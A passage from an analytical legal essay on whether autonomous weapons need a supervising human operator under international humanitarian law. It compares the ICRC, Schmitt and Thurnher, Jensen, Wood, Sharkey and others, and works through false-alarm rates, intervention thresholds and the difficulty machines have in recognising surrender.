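Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states worry that a general duty of active supervision could make "fire and forget" weapons unlawful. This objection, which is close to McFarland's point about missiles, has less force against the ICRC's position because the ICRC accepts unsupervised weapons under tight limits.

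The fixed limits on targets are harder to defend as existing law. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that distinction restricts when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but denies that it can support blanket prohibitions on existing or near-future ones. The example of the trucks on the island suggests that this is right. The ICRC's better argument is that a fixed rule would be clear and that armed forces would often lose little by following it. A commander who has found a hotel full of enemy soldiers can select it as the target and attack it with another weapon. This is a good reason to write the limits into a treaty, but it does not show that the law already contains them.

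Sari disagrees with the ICRC and argues that users cannot finish verifying a target when they activate the weapon. Verification involves gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is a military objective and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the user assessed. A commander can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not whether an object the sensor later detects is a launcher or a lorry. The duty to verify applies to that particular object. The proportionality assessment also depends on what the object is, so it remains incomplete at activation.

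The difficulty is slight for the submarine, because almost anything that matches its profile will be a lawful target. The difficulty grows when the profile is a less reliable guide to legal status. Limits set before launch can make a wrong match unlikely, but someone or something still has to confirm each target. A supervising operator can do this if there is enough time to look. Otherwise the software has to do it, and the ICRC insists that users cannot delegate judgements of lawfulness to a machine.

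## The views that a standby supervisor is unnecessary or too weak

Some lawyers reply to the ICRC that an unsupervised weapon does not take over the judgement of lawfulness from people, who already made it when they programmed the weapon and ordered its launch. If they are right, the weapon can be used lawfully without a supervising operator. Other critics think a supervising operator is too weak a safeguard and that a person should choose, or at least approve, each target.

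### Human judgement in the programming and the launch order

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in reply to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They agree with critics of these weapons that software will not soon be able to decide for itself whether civilian harm is excessive. But they think it does not have to, because a person can decide in advance and express the decision as a number.

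A programmer might set the acceptable civilian harm for destroying a tank at one death, which Schmitt and Thurnher think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The weapon would estimate the likely harm using factors such as its blast effect and the buildings nearby, and hold fire if the estimate exceeded one death. US forces already estimate harm in much the same way. Programmers could deal with doubt by scoring sensor readings, so that a child-sized figure counts against a strike and a figure launching a missile counts in favour. Schmitt and Thurnher compare these settings to rules of engagement. They expect armed forces to make the settings stricter than the law requires, if only because no person will be there to approve the strike.

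The decisive judgement is then the commander's order to deploy the weapon. The commander has to know its range, its blast radius and the values in its software, and decide whether it will act lawfully in that place. Even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful to use against a tank formation in a remote desert, but it would not be on a road that civilians also use. Similarly, Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert.

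All this assumes that a judgement made at launch is still sound when the weapon strikes. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer it is since anyone last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it. For example, suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 5% chance of civilians moving into a search area that was empty at launch. The chance that they have arrived is about 14% after half an hour and 46% after two hours.

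Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that future weapons might allow remote adjustment during an operation, for instance after intelligence reports of displaced civilians in the area. But someone has to receive the report, work out what it means for the weapon and send the new settings, which is much the same job as that of a supervising operator who acts on a proxy indicator. The argument therefore works well for short attacks in places that change little, but for a two-hour search it is closer to a reason for keeping someone on the loop.

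They also agree with the ICRC that the duty to minimise civilian harm can require a human-controlled weapon instead of an autonomous one. An army that could easily supervise its munitions might find it hard to justify launching them unsupervised.

### Letting the weapon do the legal analysis

Schmitt and Thurnher keep the legal judgement with people but move it earlier, whereas Jensen denies that it has to be human. Jensen reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis before and during an attack, which software may one day complete as well as a person or better. In Jensen's view, the standard should be the best possible application of the law, whoever or whatever applies it. Jensen cites a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who called human control a useful means of protecting civilians but not an end in itself.

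Jensen keeps the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, but the weapon itself must be able to break off, on evidence from its own sensors or from outside. Each of the eight loitering munitions would have to recognise the line of family cars and hold fire, or respond to a message that the cars were there. To ensure this, Jensen relies on weapons reviews, the legal examinations that states carry out before they field a weapon, and would have them repeated for weapons that go on learning in use.

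The argument depends on software that can do the analysis, and Jensen leaves open whether or when such software will exist. Jensen quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who raises a serious doubt. Such software learns from examples that people have labelled, but the terms of Article 57 are vague, perhaps on purpose, so that commanders can use their judgement. If experienced commanders would disagree about many past strikes, nobody can label thousands of them precisely as "excessive" or "not excessive".

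Weapons reviews are also a weaker guarantee than Jensen needs. Schmitt and Thurnher, who otherwise take his side, point out that a review generally examines the weapon as such, while proportionality and precautions depend on the circumstances of each attack. A review could establish that a munition usually recognises cars, but not that it will recognise particular cars on a particular road in fog. The commander has to judge that at launch, which raises the problem of time again.

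Jensen's argument from the text is harder to dismiss. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, who are people, but it does not explicitly require any of them to examine each engagement as it happens. Greece and Germany maintain that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, but there is no consensus among states on this.

### Control through limits on place, time and target

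Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, answers the objection that a weapon nobody can recall is out of human control by comparing such a weapon to an office thermostat. Someone who sets the thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature all day without watching the dial. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold visits, the thermostat will not adjust, but the fault lies with the person who forgot to change the setting.

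Commanders set up a weapon in a similar way. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farm machinery is unlikely to be out. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before a strike, load a list of markings that the weapon must never attack, and switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank may produce little signal. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people write the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out, and argues that meaningful control requires people in the policy loop.

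Users must also be competent, meaning that they understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and Wood would rule out weapons that keep learning in the field. If users meet these conditions, the weapon is "will-extending", because it carries out what a person decided. Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to stop deciding for themselves. The main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst who has come to trust it more than their own judgement. A person who approves forty recommendations in an hour may therefore exercise less control than a commander who spent the hour planning one unsupervised attack.

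Wood's low standard for control weakens the argument. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it and is using that control criminally. By the same reasoning, a commander can fully control a weapon and still use it unlawfully. Wood accepts this and relies on other rules, such as distinction, to forbid careless use. Wood therefore answers people who say that nobody controls an unsupervised weapon, but not those who say that a supervisor would prevent some unlawful strikes. For example, if a farmer takes a combine harvester out at night to beat the rain, the commander's assumption has failed and there is no supervisor to notice.

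### Why a power to veto may be too weak

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey starts from psychology instead of law. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that argues for limits on these weapons. The guidelines distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which suits riding a bicycle, from slow deliberation, which people need for decisions such as whether a target is lawful. Stress and time pressure disrupt deliberation, so people fall back on automatic thinking, which leads them to jump to conclusions, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. An operator may see men loading rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles, or see a man firing a gun and miss the wolf he is shooting at.

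Sharkey ranks weapons on five levels by how much of the work a person does. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reword the levels slightly and draw different conclusions from them. The definitions below use their wording.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
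| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the strike | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets planned in advance, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 | Software selects and strikes, and a person can stop it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
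| 5 | Software selects and strikes, following goals set before launch | Unacceptable | Never acceptable |

The operator on the loop is at level 4, with a short time to veto an attack. Sharkey objects that this leaves no room for doubt and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The other objection is that a level 4 weapon strikes if the operator does nothing, even though IHL presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

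This second point matters even if operators are alert and well trained. Suppose a weapon finds forty matches in an hour, one in ten of them is wrong, and the operator has time to examine thirty. If the operator can only veto, the weapon strikes the other ten unexamined, and on average one of those strikes is wrong. If the operator must approve each strike, the weapon strikes none of those ten, which on average prevents one wrong strike but also nine lawful ones.

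Schmitt and Thurnher's settings are a partial answer. Programmers could build the presumption into the software, so that the weapon strikes without approval only when the software registers little doubt. An operator who stayed silent would then let through only the clearer cases. However, this does not help when the software registers little doubt but is wrong.

Sharkey would want more than an approval button in any case. A commander or operator should:

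- have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack
- be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer lawful
- take an active mental part in the attack
- have enough time to think about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may do
- have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly

A veto power alone meets only the last of these conditions. Level 3 fails too, because an operator who sees a single recommendation tends to accept it. Sharkey and Wood therefore agree that approving a machine's suggestions can be a mere formality, but Sharkey wants people to do more of the work of selecting targets, while Wood thinks they can decide before launch.

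Taken literally, the conditions would also rule out much ordinary warfare. An artillery crew rarely has full awareness of the area it shells, and pilots regularly fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Schmitt and Thurnher insist that the law must not hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons that people operate. Sharkey's best answer would be that in these cases, as with cruise missiles, someone has usually picked out the particular target beforehand, which may not be true at level 4.

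### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of control suits every weapon. They reject a Dutch proposal under which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack, because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, even among civilians. They also reject rules so strict that they would cover a gun that only shoots down rockets. They propose a treaty that requires level 1 or 2 by default and allows less control only where states agree on an exception.

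Each exception would be an if-then rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. One rule might allow level 4 if the weapon defends a crewed ship against missiles. Swarming, learning and loitering make a weapon less predictable, so they are reasons for more control. The eight loitering munitions have at least one of these features and search for targets of opportunity on land. Under the default, a person would have to choose each target, and a supervising operator with a stop button would not be enough.

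The model rests on three tasks that Amoroso and Tamburrini assign to people: preventing breaches of IHL, keeping someone accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. Whether people prevent more breaches than machines is an empirical question, but the last task rests on a claim about human dignity that would stand even if software made fewer mistakes. A critic can accept that claim and still ask why the commander who launches the weapon is not the moral agent who decides. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reply that the commander chose a kind of target and an area, but not the people the weapon finds there.

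A default also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which is sensible if mistakes are likely and hard to foresee. But one state could block a useful exception, depending on how the treaty let states agree on exceptions. If the treaty took effect before they had agreed on one for missile defence, a ship's crew might have to select each incoming missile as a target by hand.

### A minimum time to decide

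*Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 report by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it and Congress received notice, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

ARI argues that new software makes human judgement more important. Older systems such as Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, follow fixed rules that engineers can trace. Newer targeting software learns from examples and can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar places. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which picks out objects in aerial images, initially learned from imagery of the war in Afghanistan. Maven was of little use over Ukraine in 2022, so its training data had to include new satellite images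 from there.

The case for five seconds is less convincing. ARI reasons that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps until about seven. It relies partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the traffic around them. Deciding whether a lorry carries soldiers or refugees is a different task and probably takes longer. ARI also says that an operator cannot properly assess and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second threshold. It defends five seconds as a minimum and says that operators also need training and clear displays.

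ARI presents its rule as putting a human in the loop, but a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects still gives the operator only a veto. To put a human in the loop, ARI would have to require the weapon to hold fire until someone approves.

Its main historical example also shows the limits of human approval. In 2003, after a Patriot battery in the Iraq war had shot down a British Tornado, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Days later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system automatically engaged and shot down an American F/A-18. The director had misunderstood what the order would do, rather than approving a bad recommendation. The rule requiring a human step did not prevent the accident, though a clearer control panel might have.

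The argument for approving each strike assumes that a person who has to decide will catch mistakes that a person on standby would miss. Schmitt and Thurnher answer with two cases in which people made the decision and got it wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq, looked at them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

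These cases prove that human approval can fail, but not that a veto would be safer or that software would have held fire. Software that reads an aircraft's altitude correctly may still fail to recognise it as an airliner. Testing whether a veto is safer would require comparing the same crews, with the same equipment, when they approve strikes and when they stand by to stop them. Two accidents cannot provide that comparison.

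### Defence against incoming missiles

Waiting for approval can kill people when the target is an incoming missile. Suppose a ship's radar picks up missiles at six kilometres, they fly at 300 metres a second, and the gun has to engage them before they come within 1.5 kilometres. The crew then has fifteen seconds. If an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only three, and a fourth missile that arrives with the others gets through.

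This case is Wood's main objection to requiring human control over each attack, because the requirement would outlaw systems that ships and tanks have used for years. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid the problem by making an exception for occupied sites and vehicles, and ARI avoids it with its exemption. Sharkey's guidelines contain no exception, which is probably their least defensible feature. In the example of the forty matches, nine lawful targets escaped because each strike needed approval. That may be tolerable when the targets are trucks, but nine missiles that get through could hit the ship.

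The exception is narrower than it looks because it depends on how fast the threat arrives, how few other objects could produce the same radar signature, and how few bystanders are present. Patriot was also defending against missiles, and it killed friendly aircrew because their aircraft were flying in the same airspace as the missiles. A defensive purpose therefore does not by itself justify giving the crew only a veto, and a crew near an air route may need to return to approving each shot when the threat allows.

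The exception is also hard to extend to loitering munitions that search for trucks or radars. Delaying their attack usually means a missed opportunity, though sometimes the consequences are worse, for instance when the radar is about to guide a missile at a friendly aircraft. But a commander who expects that danger can plan the attack earlier or ask for a narrow exception, which a ship's crew under fire cannot do.

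### The facts that divide the four views

These two camps, McFarland, and the ICRC disagree largely about facts that none of them establishes. McFarland's operator is useful only if proxy indicators are valid, meaning that they appear before unlawful strikes and seldom before lawful ones. ARI's account of learned software suggests that some failures give no warning. If that is typical, a supervisor adds little, and armed forces would have to rely on the ICRC's pre-launch limits or on a person who examines each target. If the indicators are valid, unsupervised use becomes harder to defend, because an army that could easily watch for them but did not would be giving up a feasible precaution.

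Valid indicators help only if operators notice them and respond sensibly. Sharkey expects people on standby to do this badly. That would weaken McFarland's position most, because it depends on a person who watches for a long time and rarely acts. If Sharkey is wrong, the practical case for having a person approve each strike becomes much weaker, although the argument from human dignity is unaffected.

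The order to stop also has to reach the weapon before it strikes. Schmitt and Thurnher expect jamming and the speed of combat to push armed forces towards weapons that work without a communications link. The same conditions would also prevent operators from approving each strike, but when the link fails, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while one that attacks unless vetoed still does.

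## Can indicators reveal an unlawful attack before it happens?

Proxy indicators can concern the weapon itself, its surroundings, its target or the course of the whole operation, and each kind is relevant to only part of the law.

### What the indicators measure

| Sign about | Indicator | What it measures | Main legal rule | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Civilian movement | People or vehicles entering the search area | Proportionality, constant care | Traffic may pass unharmed, and cameras miss people indoors |
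| Surroundings | Protected site | A red cross on a roof, or a hospital on a map | Special protection, duty to cancel | Many protected people and places carry no emblem, and maps go out of date |
| Target | Weak profile match | How closely sensor readings fit the target profile | Duty to verify targets | A civilian lorry can match perfectly |
| Target | Possible surrender | Raised hands, dropped weapons, a white flag, a spoken message | Ban on attacking people who are hors de combat | Gestures are ambiguous, and an enemy can fake them |
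| Machine | Sensor fault | Erratic or missing readings | Duty to verify targets | An enemy can deceive a healthy sensor |
| Machine | Unfamiliar input | How far readings differ from the examples used to train the software | Duty to verify, ban on indiscriminate attacks | Harmless novelty, such as fresh snow, can set it off |
| Machine | Sensor disagreement | Whether radar and camera, for example, identify the same object | Duty to verify targets | Two sensors can make the same mistake |
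| Operation | Leaving the permitted area | The weapon's reported position against its boundary | Precautions in attack | Jamming or false satellite signals can corrupt the reported position |
| Operation | Unusual strike rate | The number of strikes against the number expected | Distinction, constant care | A large enemy force also produces many strikes |

The signs about the surroundings and the operation mostly show whether the commander's assumptions before launch still hold. A munition that crosses its boundary may find a lawful target on the other side, but the commander never considered who lives there. The signs about the machine concern how strong the evidence is that a target is lawful.

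An unusual strike rate is a late sign, because some strikes must happen before anyone can count them. Suppose the commander of the eight loitering munitions expects about two strikes an hour, and the operator sees six in ten minutes. The munitions may have found an armoured column, or a fault in their shared software may be making them attack farm machinery. The count fits both explanations, but it gives the operator a reason to pause the munitions and look at what they have hit.

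### Indicators in use and indicators on paper

The best-documented cases involve people interpreting what a machine's camera shows them. Ukraine uses drones to guide Russian soldiers into captivity and in 2026 released an animated video explaining step by step how to surrender to one, according to noviny.sk's *Keď sa objaví dron, nemusí útočiť* (2026). In October 2026 the Ukrainian army said it had captured more than 250 Russian soldiers using ground robots it had set down behind Russian lines, Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* reports. People controlled those robots remotely, so the captures are not evidence that software can recognise surrender.

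US forces also estimate civilian harm before they strike, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe. Existing autonomous weapons compare sensor readings with a target profile in order to strike. Using that comparison to warn an operator about a weak match would be a different function, and the operator would need to see the match score in time to intervene.

It is unclear whether South Korea's sentry gun on the border with the North can reliably recognise surrender, or whether it can attack without a human command. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* cites claims that South Korean guns can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. A 2007 photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows the gun in a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier", but the caption does not give the result. Human Rights Watch describes a robot that fires if a human grants the command, while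 Velez-Green, writing for the website Lawfare, says it can identify and destroy targets autonomously.

Most of the other indicators are proposals. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) suggests that software could look for protective symbols, protected places and basic signs of surrender. Its example is a standard object-detection program that finds the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. One example cannot show how often the program would miss a cross covered by mud or camouflage netting. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most protected people wear no emblem, so it proposes that weapons recognise the wounded, the surrendering and the unarmed by their condition and, if possible, inform the operator.

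*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) goes further and writes such signs into the weapon's own rules. Under one rule, if a target complies with a demand to surrender, the weapon keeps tracking it but does not attack. Another rule blocks the attack if the software finds errors in the coded key the attack depends on. A boundary alarm would build on the fail-safe that Boulanin, Davison and colleagues recommend for munitions that leave their area. An alarm for unusual strike rates would address the runaway failure that McFarland warns about.

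### Why most warnings can be false

How much an operator can trust a warning depends on how rare unlawful strikes are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 of 1,000 prospective engagements would be unlawful, and that a warning system catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 995 lawful ones. On average, it would catch 4.5 unlawful engagements and raise about 50 false alarms, so only 8.3% of its roughly 54 alerts would be correct.

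The designers could make the system require stronger evidence before it raises an alert. Suppose it then catches 60% of the unlawful engagements and raises false alarms in 0.5% of the lawful ones. The operator gets about 8 alerts, of which 38% are correct, but the system misses 2 of the 5 unlawful engagements.

| Setting | Alerts | False alarms | Unlawful engagements caught | Unlawful engagements missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
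|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | about 54 | about 50 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| Strict | about 8 | about 5 | 3 | 2 | 38% |

The sensitive system's alerts are informative, since each one raises the probability of an unlawful strike about seventeen times, from 0.5% to 8.3%. Most alerts are still false because lawful engagements outnumber unlawful ones by 199 to 1. If the same system watched a weapon over a town, where 50 of 1,000 engagements would be unlawful, nearly half its alerts would be correct. Commanders therefore cannot assume that the share of correct alerts in one place will hold in another. A long run of false alarms may also change how operators respond to the next one.

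A second indicator can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the operator has two sensitive systems with independent errors, and both raise an alert. The second alert increases the chance that the engagement is unlawful from 8.3% to about 62%. But if fog causes errors in both systems, the second alert adds very little.

Agreement between sources can also make a wrong decision look safe. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The platoon's snipers reported enemy movement and its machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

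This was friendly fire, which is not the same as an unlawful attack, but an indicator might have to catch this kind of mistake. Ramos thinks that software which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But Ramos also says that all the inputs agreed, so the software would have had no contradiction to flag. It would have needed another source of data, such as the positions of friendly troops.

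The rates in the example are also hard to measure. A trial of 1,000 engagements would contain about five unlawful ones. If the system caught four of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Armed forces could stage more cases in exercises, but staged civilians may not behave like real ones, and lawyers may disagree about which staged strikes would be unlawful.

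### When a warning justifies stopping a strike

An operator who gets an alert has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the strike is unlawful, H the harm of an unlawful strike and C the cost of stopping a lawful one. If the operator lets the strike go ahead, the expected loss is pH. If the operator stops it, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. The operator should therefore intervene when

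pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H).

If an unlawful strike is twenty times as bad as stopping a lawful one, so that H = 20C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. An operator who knows only that the sensitive system has raised an alert should then stop the strike, even though eleven out of twelve such alerts are false, because the 8.3% chance that the strike is unlawful is above the threshold.

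The strict setting is still the better choice at these values. If the operator stops every strike that triggers an alert, the sensitive setting results in a loss of about 50C from lawful strikes stopped and 10C from unlawful strikes missed, or 60C in total. The strict setting results in losses of 5C and 40C, or 45C in total. Without any warnings, the five unlawful strikes would result in a loss of 100C.

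The 8.3% is an average over strong and weak alerts. If every alert under the strict setting would also appear under the sensitive one, the sensitive setting adds about 46 alerts, of which only 1.5, or 3.2%, are correct. That is below the threshold, so the extra alerts are not worth acting on unless H exceeds about 30C. A display that shows how strong each alert is would let the operator tell strong alerts from weak ones, which a single red light does not.

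The formula also treats stopping as final, although an operator can often pause a weapon, look and let it continue. A pause usually does much less harm than cancelling a strike. If a pause does 1/200 as much harm as an unlawful strike, the threshold falls to just under 0.5%, slightly less than the average risk of an engagement before any alert. The operator should then check every engagement, which is an argument for keeping a human in the loop. This argument assumes that there is time to check and that checking reveals the mistake.

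IHL does not give values for C and H. The proportionality rule has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the distinction rule prohibits attacks on civilians whatever the military advantage. What is lost by stopping an attack also depends on what the target would do if it escaped.

The formula can contradict the law. Suppose a ship's crew thinks that letting a missile through would be twenty times as bad as shooting down a civilian aircraft. The threshold then rises to 95%, so the formula would allow the gun to fire at an object that is 90% likely to be civilian. Even Norway's manual, which only requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, would forbid that. Commanders can therefore use the formula to decide how much earlier an operator should stop an attack than the law requires, but not to justify continuing one.

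### Whether software can register a legal judgement

Many states and the ICRC object that the most important rules of IHL depend on values and context, which technical indicators cannot capture. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a SIPRI workshop where 27 legal experts discussed this. Their examples included whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, whether a fighter is hors de combat and whether expected harm is "excessive".

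The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who is taking them to the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and may be attacked for as long as that participation lasts. A camera would record the same person carrying the same crate in both cases, and better sensors would not show the motive.

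A warning does not have to settle a person's legal status. Software could flag the person with the crate as someone of unclear status and leave the judgement to the operator, who might know that the base has a problem with theft. Most of the workshop's participants, and perhaps all, took a similar view, agreeing that engineers may be able to encode "doubt" in a weapon but that the code should serve as a fail-safe and not replace human evaluation. The ICRC itself writes that in cases of doubt someone must assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". People also infer legal status from signs, and the ICRC objects to fixing those signs in advance as reasons to strike.

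But the reply only covers the engagements that trigger a warning. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) considers a weapon that asks a person for permission in difficult cases. He observes that unless the weapon has to ask before every attack, it will still strike surrendering soldiers whom it has wrongly classed as fighting. A weapon with a human on the loop has the same weakness. Under the strict setting in the example, two of the five unlawful strikes would go ahead without anyone examining them.

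Whoever sets the alarm decides which strikes a person will judge. Several workshop participants pointed out that turning legal concepts into indicators requires users to quantify the value they attach to different factors. For example, if an alarm goes off when three civilian vehicles enter the area but not when two do, someone has decided that two don't require human review. A commander can defend that decision, but it is a judgement about civilian lives rather than a technical setting.

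Indicators suit some rules better than others. Checking whether a munition has left its area is a matter of measurement, and checking for a red cross on a roof is nearly so. Software can help assess whether harm would be excessive by counting the vehicles near a radar and estimating the blast, but a person still has to weigh the result against the value of destroying the radar. The United States and the United Kingdom see no rule against relying heavily on software for such judgements, provided that the decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. Some states and experts add that algorithms could help commanders find gaps in their information about a target, much as a proxy indicator does.

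The objection is therefore convincing against software that certifies strikes as lawful, but much less convincing against software that raises doubts. In practice, operators can easily confuse the two, because someone who has seen no alert for an hour may start to take the absence of alerts as confirmation that the strikes are lawful.

### Recognising surrender

Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. This protection applies even if the attacker fails to notice the surrender, provided the attacker should have recognised it in the circumstances.

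*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* argues that this wording makes the task manageable for a machine. People who want to surrender must make that clear, so the attacker doesn't have to guess their intentions. The signals are also fairly standard. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, show a white flag or call out, while aircraft waggle their wings and ships lower their flags. Many of these acts also leave people unable to fight, which gives a sensor something physical to detect.

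Sparrow, who writes about the ethics of these weapons rather than their legality, thinks recognition will be much harder. Finding a soldier is easier than telling what the soldier is doing. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify soldiers by looking for a person-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a soldier standing with raised hands over a dropped rifle could fit that description.

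Signals of surrender also differ between countries and kinds of unit, so Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldiers must intend to stop fighting and submit, and to make this so plain to the enemy that failing to see it would be unreasonable. The ICRC notes that states do not agree even on what a white flag means.

These positions are closer than they look. A machine may well learn to recognise a soldier who stands in the open with empty hands raised. It is less likely to recognise wounded soldiers who are protected because they can no longer defend themselves, since they may give no signal at all. The ICRC mentions soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's line to get medical care. A sensor may have difficulty distinguishing a wounded soldier crawling forward for help from an attacker crawling forward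 to throw a grenade.

The law expects attackers to know less when they can see less. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* cites a war crimes trial after the Second World War for the rule that courts judge people on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman in a trench can hear screams and look at a wounded enemy, while the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot. An operator with a live picture from a drone hovering thirty metres up is arguably closer to the infantryman, and a surrender alarm would add to what the operator can be expected to know.

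Agreed procedures would make surrender easier to recognise. Ukraine's video shows soldiers what to do when a drone appears, so whoever controls the drone knows what to look for. Sparrow discusses a more ambitious idea, that all military units could carry electronic "surrender beacons". Either would help a machine more than a general rule about clear intentions does. But a soldier who has never seen the video, or whose beacon has no power, still has the same right to surrender.

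In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026), founder of the advocacy group Human Flag Association, proposes that military AI should recognise signs of surrender and pass ambiguous cases to a person. Nardacci accepts that existing law does not require any particular design, but argues that leaving out a technically achievable safeguard may deserve legal scrutiny. Whether a safeguard is achievable would depend on tests, including whether a prototype works in a realistic environment, how quickly it responds, how many surrenders it detects, and how many of its alerts are correct.

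Nardacci wants the safeguard built into the machine mainly because machines act faster than people can assess a situation. But the proposal also sends the hard cases to a person, who would face the same problem. It works only if the weapon also refuses to attack until the person has decided, which is one of the possible designs Nardacci lists. The weapon would then have a human in the loop for the ambiguous cases and a human on the loop for the rest.

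People also disagree about how reliable such a system must be. Sparrow sets out three standards: a machine might have to do as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. The first would save lives if machines replaced careless soldiers, but it would also judge machines against that carelessness. An alarm that supplements an operator could be useful well below any of these standards, as long as nobody treats the absence of a warning as evidence that an attack is lawful.

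If a weapon cannot recognise surrender, the number of strikes matters. The ICRC warns that using such weapons against people on a large scale, including in swarms, could break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction*, which otherwise disagrees with the ICRC about these weapons, accepts that they arguably need at least minimal means of recognising people who are hors de combat. Otherwise, armed forces would have to avoid the problem through how they use the weapons, for instance by limiting them to single strikes so that no later strike kills people wounded by the first.

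### Confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

A weak profile match is a useful warning only if the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Software that learns from examples is often just as confident in its mistakes. Suppose engineers use pictures of tanks and cars to train a program to label every object as one or the other. Given a picture of a combine harvester, it may report a tank with 97% confidence because the harvester looks much more like a tank than a car. The score measures only how much better one label fits than the other, even when both are wrong.

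ARI argues that such errors come without warning. A program trained on aerial images of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. In ARI's view, neither the operators nor the software can reliably detect the problem in real time.

An operator with another source of information can catch the software's mistakes. If a separate video feed shows a harvester, the operator can tell that the label is wrong, even if the software reports high confidence. People also noticed that the Pentagon's Maven programme was of little use over Ukraine, but they were using it to monitor the movement of refugees and had more time than an operator whose munition is already diving at a target.

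Engineers can also build a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs. A common method records what the training examples look like to the program and measures how much each new input differs from them. The harvester should then stand out even though the program classifies it as a tank. The designers still have to decide how much difference triggers the alarm. If they set the threshold low, a weapon trained in summer may raise an alert for almost everything after the first snow.

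Even a perfect alarm for unfamiliar objects would not go off for a familiar model of lorry, regardless of who was inside. It helps with the duty to verify a target when the object is hard to identify, but not when its legal status is in doubt.

Published accuracy figures can overstate how well software handles unfamiliar inputs. Varga (2026) re-examined a gesture-recognition system for which Liu and Szirányi had reported near-perfect accuracy. Recognising gestures matters for communication between people and drones, and would matter for detecting surrender. Liu and Szirányi had split their images at random into training and test sets, so images of the same people ended up in both, and the program could score well by recognising people from the training images.

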